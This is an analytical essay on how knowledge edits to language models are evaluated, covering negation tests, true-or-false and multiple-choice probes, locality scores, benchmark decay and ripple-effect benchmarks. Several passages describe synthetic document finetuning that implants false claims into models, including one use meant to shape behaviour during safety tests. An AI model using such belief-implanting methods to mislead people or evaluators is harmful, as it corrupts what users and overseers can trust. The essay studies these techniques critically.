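| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" | Rectified efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 96.0% | 83.0% | 17.8 |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 93.6% | 86.8% | 6.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 89.8% | 73.2% | 27.3 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 64.2% | 36.2% | 44.6 |

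Rectified efficacy is Liu and colleagues' summary score. They subtract each conflicting score from each agreeing one and average the four differences, which comes to

$$\text{Rectified efficacy} = \frac{(PP + NN) - (PN + NP)}{2}$$

where P and N stand for positive and negated, the first letter for the edit and the second for the test. A perfect method would score 100. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit scored 17.8, because the model still produced "English" after "is not" in 73.1% of cases. Results on Qwen2.5-7B were similar, at 86.0% for the ordinary prompt and 63.4% for the negated one.

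The result is unsurprising because these methods write the new value at the last token of the subject's name. A language model processes text from left to right, so the edited matrix returns the same vector at that token whether "is" or "is not" follows. Any difference must arise later, when the model combines that vector with the word "not".

### How unedited models handle "not"

Ordinary facts go through the same later processing. "French", too, was presumably available at "Darrieux" before the model reached the negation. The 73.1% is therefore hard to interpret without two figures from the unedited model, which Liu and colleagues don't report. One is how often it continues "is not" with "English", since some of the 73.1% may predate the edit. The other is how often it continues "is not" with "French", which would show how well the model negates a fact from its original training.

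Results from other material suggest that language models handle negation poorly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six unedited models 648 pairs of prompts, with and without a negation. Models continued "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right one of two candidate answers on 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones, and Qwen2.5 fell from 93.5% to 57.6%. In 97.4% of Llama's pairs, the negation shifted the model's preference toward the right answer, though often not far enough to change which answer it preferred. Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that commonly occur with the negated one. When they blocked that attention, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%.

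Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Liu and colleagues edited. They added one "not" to statements that the model had to check against given information, which made true statements false and false ones true. The model's accuracy on question-answering items dropped from 76.5% to 55.3%. They also used AlphaEdit to write 1,000 negated facts into the model, but this improved its handling of negated text only slightly.

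An edited model that writes "is not English" may therefore be handling the new fact the same way it handles its old ones. That would still be a failure of coherence in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, but the edit wouldn't have caused it.

Liu and colleagues have better evidence in the test that pairs a negated edit with an ordinary question, although they put less weight on it. They edited the model to say that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, then asked what it is. On CounterFact, the model gave the edit target (English, in this example) 83.0% of the time. An unedited model rarely gives CounterFact's false answers, and the question contains no negation for the model to process, so the score must come mainly from the edit. This implies that the procedure writes much the same thing into the weights whether the sentence affirms the fact or denies it. The result supports the idea that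 the method writes a link, but it doesn't settle how the model uses that link afterwards.

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. Their figures for Wiki-Counterfact contradict this, at least for the negated question. AlphaEdit's score there fell from 65.4% to 4.2%, and none of the nine methods scored above 8.2% on Llama. Liu and colleagues don't explain the exception, and they describe the unwanted answers as more frequent on this dataset, although their table shows that they were much rarer. Even so, 36.2% of the negated edits still produced the target on the ordinary question.

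The lenient rule, which compares the two answers' probabilities, raises the 4.2% to 78.2%. So after "is not" the edited model seldom writes the target but still usually ranks it above the old answer. A model with a changed belief should give "is not French" a higher probability than "is not English". But an unedited model that handled negation correctly would also rank "is not English" higher, so the 78.2% needs a baseline even more than the 73.1% does.

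### Asking whether the statement is true

For their fact-checking test, Liu and colleagues joined each prompt to its edit target to make a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". They instructed the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply only "True" or "False". The edit target is in the question, so the model can't succeed by producing it. AlphaEdit's results were:

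| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B: efficacy | Qwen2.5-7B: judged true | Llama-3-8B: efficacy | Llama-3-8B: judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 86.0% | 31.2% | 95.6% | 76.5% |
| zsRE | 82.4% | 47.3% | 94.2% | 70.9% |
| MQuAKE | 14.2% | 16.8% | 91.4% | 33.5% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 42.0% | 16.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The 31.2% should be compared with zero, not with the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues left out statements on which the unedited model gave neither verdict, and statements it called true both before and after the edit, so an edit that changed no verdicts would score zero. The 31.2% is close to the share of verdicts that the edit turned from "false" to "true", so the edit had some effect on nearly a third of the cases. The exclusions also make the score slightly too low, because statements that went from "true" to "false" count as failures but those that stayed "true"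 aren't counted.

A general lean towards "false" could also keep the score down. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models answering in English lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. That bias may not extend to "false", but the instruction to be strict could also push the model towards "false".

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, deals with this problem by measuring both sensitivity, which is how well the answers separate true statements from false ones, and the criterion, which is how much evidence it takes before the judge says "true". *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied the framework to unedited models. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, before any training as assistants, answered "False" to almost every negated statement about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China",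 even though probes on their activations separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. Finetuning on example dialogues greatly improved the answers, and the probes still separated the statements perfectly. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* reported a related result for BERT, an early language model.

 In that 2019 paper, pretrained BERT modelled negation badly, but a finetuned version correctly classified sentences as true or false.

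Laubrock also tested true and false statements drawn from CounterFact. After full training, the six models ranked a random true statement above a random false one between 83 and 92% of the time (converted from his sensitivity scores). Models thus judge ordinary facts fairly well in the true-or-false format, so the format's difficulty alone is unlikely to explain 31.2%. The edited model might still be reluctant to call anything true, which could be tested by asking it about "French" as well. If it rejects both languages, it has this reluctance, and if it accepts "French", the old belief is probably still there. Liu and colleagues report verdicts only on statements that the edit should have made true.

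On MQuAKE with Qwen2.5-7B, eight of the nine methods scored between 11.9 and 16.8% on the fact-checking test. The ninth, EMMET, scored 74.1%, even though it produced the edit target only 38.2% of the time. EMMET may have changed beliefs that the model then failed to express, or it may only have made the model more likely to say "true". Without false statements as a control, we can't tell which from the score.

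Liu and colleagues discuss the Qwen results in the main text and leave Llama's to an appendix. Llama accepted 76.5% of the CounterFact statements after AlphaEdit, and on Wiki-Counterfact its acceptance rate was slightly higher than its efficacy. These figures suggest that many edits to Llama affected more than the next word, which doesn't fit the claim that editing success is mostly illusory. However, a familiar pairing of "Darrieux" and "English" could explain some of the verdicts. Asking for a verdict on "Her mother tongue is not English" would help rule that out, because the pairing is still there but the right answer is "false".

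### Choosing between the old answer and the new

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a self-assessment question that offers the old answer as option A and the edit target as option B, and the model replies with a letter. A second version adds option C, which the model may choose if it is uncertain. They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where an edited model writes the edit target in free generation but doesn't choose it from the options.

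They used 1,000 zsRE questions and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they edited with AlphaEdit, RLEdit (which treats editing as a reinforcement learning problem) and UltraEdit (designed for very large numbers of edits, and partly Gu's own work). The first three rows below give efficacy under different scoring rules, and the last gives the share of questions on which the model chose the edit target:

| Measure | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
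|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 45.7% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Free generation, exact match | 18.1% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 58.5% |
| Language model as judge | 34.0% | 84.4% | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Self-assessment question | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |

Teacher forcing inflates the scores in the first row, as it did in earlier studies. In free generation, RLEdit's model wrote the edit target for 72.5% of the questions, but it chose the target for only 41.9% on the self-assessment question. If both figures cover the same questions, at least 30.6% of them were cases of surface compliance. The unedited model already chose the target 33.7% of the time, so RLEdit raised that rate by about 8 points and UltraEdit by less than 4.

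Gu and colleagues also computed a likelihood margin, the log-probability of the edit target minus that of the old answer:

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \log p(y^* \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

RLEdit's average margin was 8.17. With natural logarithms, the edit target is about 3,500 times as probable as the old answer when the model completes the question. When the prompt included both answers, the same model chose the old one more often than not. A large margin on one prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will choose the new answer in another format.

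AlphaEdit did much better. Its model chose the target about as often as it wrote it, and the 79.4% is not far from the 70.9% that Liu and colleagues got from their true-or-false test on the same model and dataset. On these figures, surface compliance is a serious problem for two of the three editors and a much smaller one for AlphaEdit, although Gu and colleagues call it pervasive. Some caution is needed because zsRE's targets are mostly correct answers. The model may have partly learned them already, which would make them easier to edit in than a false claim about Darrieux.

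The order of the options doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Gu and colleagues swapped the options, the rate at which the unedited model chose the target changed by only about 2 points. They didn't repeat the check on the edited models. Their paper is also inconsistent about which questions some of the results cover. One passage places RLEdit and UltraEdit below the unedited model, but they are slightly higher in the table above.

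### Adding a passage of evidence

Gu and colleagues next placed short passages, of about 60 words each, before the question. A passage supported the old answer, the edit target or a third answer that wasn't among the options, or else it was about something irrelevant. The unedited model wrote the passages for its own old answers, and a larger model wrote the others. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the edit target:

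| Passage | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |
| Supports the old answer | 14.0% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| Supports the edit target | 88.5% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Irrelevant | 17.6% | 69.4% | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| Supports a third answer | 31.5% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 30.1% |

Gu and colleagues take sensitivity like AlphaEdit's drop from 79.4% to 5.9% as a sign that editing disturbs the old memory without properly replacing it. The unedited model's results weaken this reading. When given a passage in favour of the edit target, the unedited model chose that target 88.5% of the time, so its original answers changed almost as readily as the edited answers of AlphaEdit's model. The instructions also told the models to use the given information. Someone who believed that Darrieux grew up speaking English might reasonably change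 their mind after reading a biography that said otherwise.

The irrelevant passages are a fairer test of stability because they give no reason to change an answer. AlphaEdit's model lost 10 points with these passages and 26 with the passages that supported a third answer. With the latter, it also expressed uncertainty much more often when that was allowed. That seems a sensible response to evidence against both options, though Gu and colleagues call it a cognitive deadlock.

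### Editing the same facts again

A developer may have to correct an edit later. To simulate this, Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 facts in three rounds, first to the correct answers, then to false ones, then back to the correct ones. In each round, they measured how often the model chose that round's target answer.

| Editor | First round (correct) | Second round (false) | Third round (correct again) |
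|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

The fall in the second round is hard to interpret because the target changed from a true answer to a false one, and Gu and colleagues do not report how often the unedited model chooses the false one. The first and third rounds can be compared because they share a target, and AlphaEdit lost over 22 points between them. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to residues of the conflicting edits, but by the third round the model had also received 3,000 edits instead of 1,000, and Yang and colleagues had already found that later edits damage earlier ones. Separating the two explanations would require replacing the second round with edits to unrelated facts and checking whether the third round still fell short.

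### An intact belief or a new format

Gu and colleagues conclude from surface compliance that the edit left the old belief in place. The best evidence is that models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit mostly chose the same answers as the unedited model. If the edits had erased the old answers without making the new ones available in this format, we would expect the models' choices to be closer to guessing.

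But some of the old answers were hardly beliefs. When asked who discovered 14 Irene, an asteroid found by John Russell Hind in 1851, the unedited model answered "Aubert", and its supporting passage described 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope. Gu and colleagues counted an answer as a firm belief if the model repeated it after reading its own passage, which is a weak check when the passage supports that answer. On a third of the questions, the unedited model chose the edit target over the answer it had supposedly believed.

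When "uncertain" was an option, the models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose it far more often than the unedited model did. This is also evidence against a fully intact belief, because a model with its old belief intact should have kept choosing the old answer. The edits seem to have weakened the old answer in this format without establishing the new one.

Another possibility, given Laubrock's results, is that the model represents the new fact but doesn't use it when it has to reply with a letter or a verdict. His models failed on negated statements whose truth was fully recoverable from their activations. He didn't study edited models, so his results show only that a model can answer wrongly in one format while its activations contain the right information.

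Offering only "English" and "Dutch" in the Darrieux question, without "French", would help to decide between these explanations. If the model picked "English", the edit would have carried over to the multiple-choice format, but not strongly enough to make the model choose the new answer when the old one was also available. If it picked at random, the edit would have failed to transfer. Asking the same kinds of questions about facts that the model learned in ordinary training would show how much of the failure is due to the format. The model would not have a settled belief that Darrieux's mother tongue was English in any of these cases, but it would still believe that it was French in only some of them.

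## Checking that unrelated knowledge is unchanged

After the edit, a model that gives English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue may also give it as Montesquieu's. The edit would then have made "English" a more likely answer to any question about a mother tongue, without changing a belief about Darrieux in particular. Efficacy scores can't distinguish this from a changed belief about Darrieux, so researchers also test locality, which some papers call specificity. Locality is how far answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

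### Neighbouring prompts and reference answers

On CounterFact, researchers use each record's neighbouring prompts, such as those about Montesquieu and Léon Blum, which share the old answer. An edit is more likely to spill over onto these prompts than onto questions about chemistry, because little but the name differs from the edited prompt. The usual score compares two candidate answers. If Q is the set of neighbouring prompts, y the old answer and y* the edit target, and p again denotes probability under the edited model, then

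$$\text{Locality}_{\text{comparison}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\,[\,p(y \mid q) > p(y^* \mid q)\,]$$

The model passes on Léon Blum if it ranks "French" above "English".

zsRE's targets are mostly correct answers, so it has no false rival for this comparison. Each unrelated question comes with a reference answer instead. One question is who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*, and the reference is "Hugo Weaving". A strict scorer gives a point only if the model generates exactly this string. Most papers apply the same teacher-forcing rule as for efficacy, with the reference answer in place of the edit target.

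All of these scores describe only the edited model, but locality concerns how it differs from the model before the edit.

### Trying the scores on an unedited model

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, a critique from January 2026, makes three objections. The reference answer may differ from what the model believed before the edit. If the unedited model believed that Blum's mother tongue was German, an edit that left this belief unchanged would still fail the test. Matching against a fixed string also works poorly for open-ended answers, because a model that writes "MIT" gets no credit when the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The score also partly reflects how easily the later pieces of an answer follow from the earlier ones, as in "Stratford-upon-Avon".

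To see how much this matters, the team asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality queries from each dataset. They used GPT-5-nano to judge whether each answer agreed with the reference, then scored the queries where it agreed separately from those where it didn't.

| Dataset | Model's own answer | Share of queries | Exact match | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Agrees with the reference | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% (teacher forcing) |
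| zsRE | Disagrees | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% (teacher forcing) |
| CounterFact | Agrees with the reference | 51% | 35.7% | 97.6% (comparison) |
| CounterFact | Disagrees | 49% | 0.0% | 81.2% (comparison) |

On zsRE, teacher forcing barely distinguishes the questions the model can answer from those it can't. If an edit erased everything the model knew about these questions, so that the ones it could answer scored like the ones it couldn't, the total would fall by only about one point, from 38.6% to 37.6%. Exact match gives almost no credit even for correct answers, probably because a chat model tends to reply in a sentence and the reference answer is a bare name.

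Comparing two candidates works better because it separates the two groups, though the test is lenient. The probability of "French" for Léon Blum could drop from 80% to 5%, and the model would still pass as long as "English" stayed below 5%. The critique attributes such scores partly to the fluency of the candidate answers. Partial knowledge may also explain some of the 81.2%, because a model that fails to complete the sentence with "French" may still have learned that Blum was more likely to speak French than English.

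Edited models can even score higher than the unedited one. After 2,000 zsRE edits, teacher-forced locality rose from 38.6% to 43.3% with MEMIT and to 48.0% with AdaEdit, a related method. Gu and colleagues got a similar result on their own zsRE questions, where RLEdit raised teacher-forced locality from 38.2% to 49.2%. But the same model's score fell from 16.2% to 14.2% in free generation, and from 44.4% to 41.0% with a language model as judge. Edits to other facts can't have taught a model the answers to unrelated questions, such as who played Desmond Doss's father, but they may have taught it to give short, bare answers, which are easier to match with the references.

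### Measuring the change directly

The critique's replacement needs no reference answer. It compares the model's probabilities for the next token after the question, before and after the edit. With p₀ for the unedited model, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q) = \sum_t p_0(t \mid q)\,\log\frac{p_0(t \mid q)}{p(t \mid q)}$$

It is zero if nothing has changed and has no upper limit. Because its values are hard to interpret, the team also reports top-k overlap, the share of the k most probable tokens that stay in the top k after the edit.

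Suppose that only four tokens can follow "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is", and that two different edits to Darrieux have these effects:

| Next token | Before | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| a | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| the | 10% | 11% | 35% |
| English | 5% | 6% | 20% |

Both edits pass the comparison test, since "French" still beats "English". For edit B, the divergence with natural logarithms is

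$$0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.30} + 0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.15} + 0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.35} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.20} \approx 0.593 + 0 - 0.125 - 0.069 \approx 0.40$$

and for edit A the same sum is about 0.002. Edit A keeps the most probable token, so its top-1 overlap is 100%. Edit B replaces it with "the" and gets 0%. With k = 2, edit B keeps "French" but loses "a", which gives 50%.

To check which measures respond to real differences, the team varied λ, the weight MEMIT gives to preserving old facts, from 150 to 1,500,000. A larger λ should protect unrelated facts better. Across 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the comparison score varied only from 87.1% to 89.7%, while top-1 overlap varied from 74.1% to 95.4%. On zsRE, teacher-forced locality was lowest, at 39.4%, at the largest λ.

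This experiment is weaker evidence against the comparison score than the paper suggests. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose results are in an appendix, the score fell from 85.5% to 68.5% as λ decreased, ranking all the settings in the expected order. The test is also somewhat circular. The λ term limits how far the edited layers' outputs move, so a measure of movement in the final output will naturally follow λ, even though the output can move without the model losing knowledge.

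The measures also give different pictures of the editing methods. These results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 edits made in a single batch:

| Editor | CounterFact: efficacy | CounterFact: comparison | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | zsRE: teacher forcing | zsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6% | 89.3% | 100% | 38.6% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
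| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 87.2% | 71.2% | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| AdaEdit | 99.0% | 84.1% | 62.4% | 48.0% | 13.8% |
| RLEdit | 57.8% | 49.2% | 2.6% | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| WISE | 18.0% | 83.4% | 97.7% | 39.3% | 53.1% |

On zsRE, AdaEdit has the best locality by teacher forcing and one of the worst by top-1 overlap. RLEdit looks nearly harmless by teacher forcing, but it changed the model's most probable next token on more than 98% of the questions. AlphaEdit is meant to leave old facts untouched, but it altered more than MEMIT did. Its average KL divergence on CounterFact was 0.63 against MEMIT's 0.43, which is close to edit B in the example above.

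Top-1 overlap has its own weakness, because it compares only the first token after the question. If the edits teach a model to reply "Hugo Weaving" where it used to begin with "The", the top token changes even though the model's knowledge hasn't. Such changes of style probably account for a good deal of the low overlap on zsRE. CounterFact's prompts are unfinished sentences, which leave less room for a change of style, and most editors have much higher overlap there. The team acknowledges that checking one position misses other aspects of what a model generates.

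WISE kept the top token on 97.7% of CounterFact's neighbouring prompts, but its comparison score dropped by 5.9 points. If both figures cover the same prompts, the edit target became more likely than the old answer on at least 3.6% of them without any change in the top token. For the Darrieux edit, this would mean that "English" had become more likely than "French" for Blum while the top token was still "a". The comparison is worth keeping because it tests for the error that an edit is most likely to spread.

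Gu and colleagues use a before-and-after measure that covers the whole answer. They take the answer that the unedited model gave to an unrelated question and record how much its log-probability changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{unrel}} = \left|\,\log p(\hat y_0 \mid q) - \log p_0(\hat y_0 \mid q)\,\right|$$

where ŷ₀ is the unedited model's answer. The average was 6.32 for AlphaEdit, 4.71 for RLEdit and 2.46 for UltraEdit. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical changes in probability by factors of about 560, 110 and 12. AlphaEdit does worse than RLEdit here, the reverse of the table above. Gu and colleagues made their edits in succession, the setting for which RLEdit's developers designed it, so a locality score applies only to the editing schedule that produced it.

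### General ability as edits accumulate

Fact-by-fact tests can also miss damage to abilities such as reading or following instructions. This damage is rarely visible after a single edit, but it builds up over many. AlphaEdit's comparison score on CounterFact was 87.2% after 2,000 edits in one batch, whereas Fang and colleagues reported 67.9% after 2,000 edits in succession.

Jung and colleagues ran general benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after a long sequence of edits. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two candidates fits a sentence, and ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions. SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers aren't in the passage. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those about format.

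| Editor | Winogrande | ARC | SQuADv2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.8% | 80.2% | 50.3% | 53.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 71.6% | 77.2% | 65.4% | 48.1% |
| WISE | 73.8% | 77.8% | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| MEMIT | 50.0% | 24.4% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 74.8% | 80.2% | 50.3% | 53.2% |

The model edited with MEMIT did no better than guessing on the first two benchmarks and got nothing right on the third. This helps explain why efficacy collapsed after 1,000 successive edits, as Yang and colleagues reported in 2025. When the whole model has broken down like this, a failed edit is no longer evidence about how the model stores the fact.

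After editing, the model in WISE did almost as well as before on multiple-choice benchmarks but lost most of its ability on the two tasks that require writing an answer. Multiple-choice benchmarks alone would not have revealed this loss. AlphaEdit's 15-point gain on SQuADv2 is suspicious because it may come from shorter answers, which match the benchmark's reference strings more often, rather than from better reading.

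Even AlphaEdit's overall performance dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits when Jung and colleagues extended the sequence to 5,000 zsRE edits. A developer who planned to correct a model every day would need to know how many edits that model could take before a similar drop, and a locality test after the first few edits wouldn't reveal this.

### Implanted claims in unrelated answers

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) creates a different risk, because training on tens of thousands of documents about one claim can make a model bring up that claim in unrelated answers. For example, a model trained on documents that describe Darrieux as an English speaker might mention her in an answer about French grammar. Neighbouring prompts wouldn't necessarily catch this, since the model could still correctly give French as Montesquieu's language.

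Slocum and colleagues' recipe includes a document tag and ordinary web pages to prevent this leakage. The model learns to bring up the claim after the tag, which ordinary conversations don't contain. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes experiments at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that dropped the tag and sometimes the web pages too. Højmark and Scheurer wanted the claim to affect the model's behaviour in safety tests, but models often recalled it only when asked, not during a task. The leakage that Slocum and colleagues tried to suppress was therefore useful to them. How much leakage is acceptable depends on what the edit is for, although a claim that surfaces everywhere behaves less like an ordinary belief, since people who know a fact such as Darrieux's mother tongue seldom bring it up.

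The documents can also contain accidental content. The model that wrote Højmark and Scheurer's synthetic documents kept reusing the name "Sarah Chen", and at one point they counted 439,000 occurrences. They responded by making a list of names and patterns to avoid and adding random names to the prompts. Without such a check, the training might teach a model far more about Sarah Chen than about the intended claim, and tests built around the claim would not detect this.

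Another side effect was that some replies began normally but then trailed off into random tokens or text resembling a web page instead of ending properly. This happened in 2 to 10% of outputs from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but almost never with Kimi K2.5. Scores on IFEval and on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, also fell in some models. Højmark and Scheurer think these problems arose partly because the models were trained on plain documents after they had already learned to chat. A researcher who replied to their post reported no loss of capability when SDF came before the chat training, but that work was still unpublished.

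Finetuning can leave traces in a model's activations that don't show in its answers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares activations before and after finetuning on narrow material. The tests included SDF on five sets of false claims, among them bad advice on baking cakes and a false account of a Kansas abortion vote. The differences in activations revealed what the training was about, but mixing in pretraining data mostly removed these traces. The web pages that Slocum and colleagues mixed into training may therefore reduce such traces as well as protect the wording of unrelated answers.

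Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to confine claims even more tightly. They trained one model on documents about more than a thousand false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a tag in the prompt. The goal was a model that accepts whatever fact a user puts in the tag and is unchanged when there is no tag. They achieved this at the learning rate they chose. When they doubled the rate, the model began to accept false facts without the tag, and its performance with the tag was no better. Testing only whether the model accepted facts in the tag would have shown no difference between the two learning rates.

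### Telling real things from invented ones

An edit may also weaken a general ability that no list of facts covers. SDF documents describe things that don't exist in the confident tone of textbooks and news reports, so a model trained on them might become readier to believe in other things that don't exist. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used a simple test for this, which Sutradhar and Roger repeated on Qwen3-8B. The prompt asks, for example, whether orrenite is real or fictional and begins the answer with "It is". The score for an entity e is

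$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

averaged over three wordings and three system prompts. Reality separation is the mean score of 24 real entities minus the mean score of 24 fictional ones, so a perfect model gets 1 and a model that can't tell the difference gets 0. Each fictional entity has a real partner of the same type. Orrenite, an invented mineral, goes with olivine, and the invented Ondari River goes with the Irrawaddy. A second set uses famous fiction such as Hogwarts, paired with Eton College.

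| Model | Mean score, invented entities | Mean score, their real partners | Separation, invented | Separation, famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.008 | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| SDF on one fact | 0.343 | 0.963 | 0.620 | 0.925 |
| SDF with facts in the prompt | 0.116 | 0.958 | 0.842 | 0.985 |

The middle row shows average results for 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. Their mean score for invented entities rose from under 1% to 34%, even though the training was unrelated to orrenite or the Ondari River. Accuracy on three general benchmarks stayed within noise of the unedited model's, so ordinary capability tests would not have detected the change.

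A general preference for the word "real" could also explain this result. Subtracting one mean from the other is supposed to cancel that preference, but this works poorly when the real entities already score close to 1 and have little room to rise. The famous-fiction set provides some evidence against this explanation, because the real entities' mean score fell slightly, from 0.994 to 0.988, when a general preference should have raised it. The models also still favoured "fictional" on average for invented entities, so they had become less sure but had not started to classify everything as real.

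The result may not carry over to every form of SDF. Sutradhar and Roger seem to have trained the single-fact models without web pages in the mixture, and Slocum and colleagues' recipe might do less harm. This would be easy to check, because the test needs only the probabilities of two words. For the Darrieux edit, a researcher could ask the model about invented actresses before and after training. If the model became more likely to accept them too, its acceptance of an English-speaking Darrieux would be weaker evidence of a specific new belief.

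### When an unchanged answer is a failure

A locality score means little without the efficacy score from the same run, because a method that changes nothing scores perfectly on locality. GRACE came close to this in Jung and colleagues' tests. It left every general benchmark score exactly as it was, but its efficacy in free generation on MQuAKE-Remastered was only 3.5%. WISE's high top-1 overlap on CounterFact likewise came with an efficacy of 18.0%.

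Measures that compare an edited model with the original also have the limitation that they count every change as damage. If an edit happened to correct a mistake about Léon Blum, the KL divergence would rise, just as it would for a new error. Reference answers are imperfect, but they can distinguish a correction from a new error.

More importantly, every locality test depends on someone deciding which questions are unrelated to the edit. Montesquieu's language is a safe choice, since it doesn't depend on Darrieux's. Her mother's language is less clear, and if the edit changes a law of physics or a moral judgement, it may be hard to find questions whose answers should certainly stay the same. If the edited model still answers that Darrieux's mother spoke only French, the test counts this as a success when the question is listed as unrelated, but the answer may equally show that the model didn't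 incorporate the edit's implications.

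## Checking that the consequences follow

If Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, then she and Léon Blum, a native French speaker, had different mother tongues. Darrieux played the lead in the 1953 film *The Earrings of Madame de…*, so it also follows that the film's star grew up speaking English. The edit mentions neither Blum nor the film. Someone who believed the new claim would still accept both conclusions, but a model with only a link from her name to the word "English" might accept neither. Propagation, which some papers call portability or ripple effects, is the extent to which beliefs that follow from the edited one change with it.

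Researchers test several kinds of consequence. For the Darrieux edit, the questions and likely answers would be:

| Kind | Question | If the edit propagated | After a shallow edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | Which French film stars had English as their mother tongue? | A list that includes Darrieux | Other names |
| Alias | What was the mother tongue of Danielle Yvonne Marie Antoinette Darrieux? | English | English or French |
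| Logical consequence | Did Darrieux and Léon Blum have the same mother tongue? | No | Yes |
| Chain that starts with the edited fact | In which country did Darrieux's mother tongue originate? | England | France |
| Chain that ends with the edited fact | What was the mother tongue of the star of *The Earrings of Madame de…*? | English | French |

Reversal is a poor test here because many people share a mother tongue. It works better for a relation such as "CEO of", where there is normally one answer in each direction. The alias test is easy for a method like ROME to pass because her short and full names both end in "Darrieux", and ROME computes its key at the last token of the subject's name. Each of these consequences follows strictly from the edit, either alone or combined with one other fact. Other consequences only become more likely, such as that her mother spoke English, and they need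 a different kind of test.

### The first benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2023 established these tests. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They took triples from Wikidata covering 54 relations, and for each relation they wrote a sentence template and rules for which other facts depend on it. If an edit changes someone's mother, for instance, their siblings and aunts should change too. A program used these rules to generate an average of 19 to 27 questions per edit for 4,000 edits. Half the edits are real facts that had recently entered Wikidata, and the other half are false claims about random or popular subjects.

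The questions fall under six criteria. Cohen and colleagues illustrate them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

- Logical generalisation: Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe.
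- Subject aliasing: Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- Relation specificity: Prince's mother is still the same person.

The last two criteria are really locality tests on the edited subject, so an average over all six mixes propagation with damage.

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had made the model give the new fact, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. For example, they checked that a model could name a woman's children before they edited it to say she was someone's mother and asked for that person's siblings. The models could write at most 20 tokens, which left little room to reason aloud.

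With ROME, MEMIT and MEND, average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy on logical consequences varied widely. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects are harder because more of the model's other knowledge depends on them.

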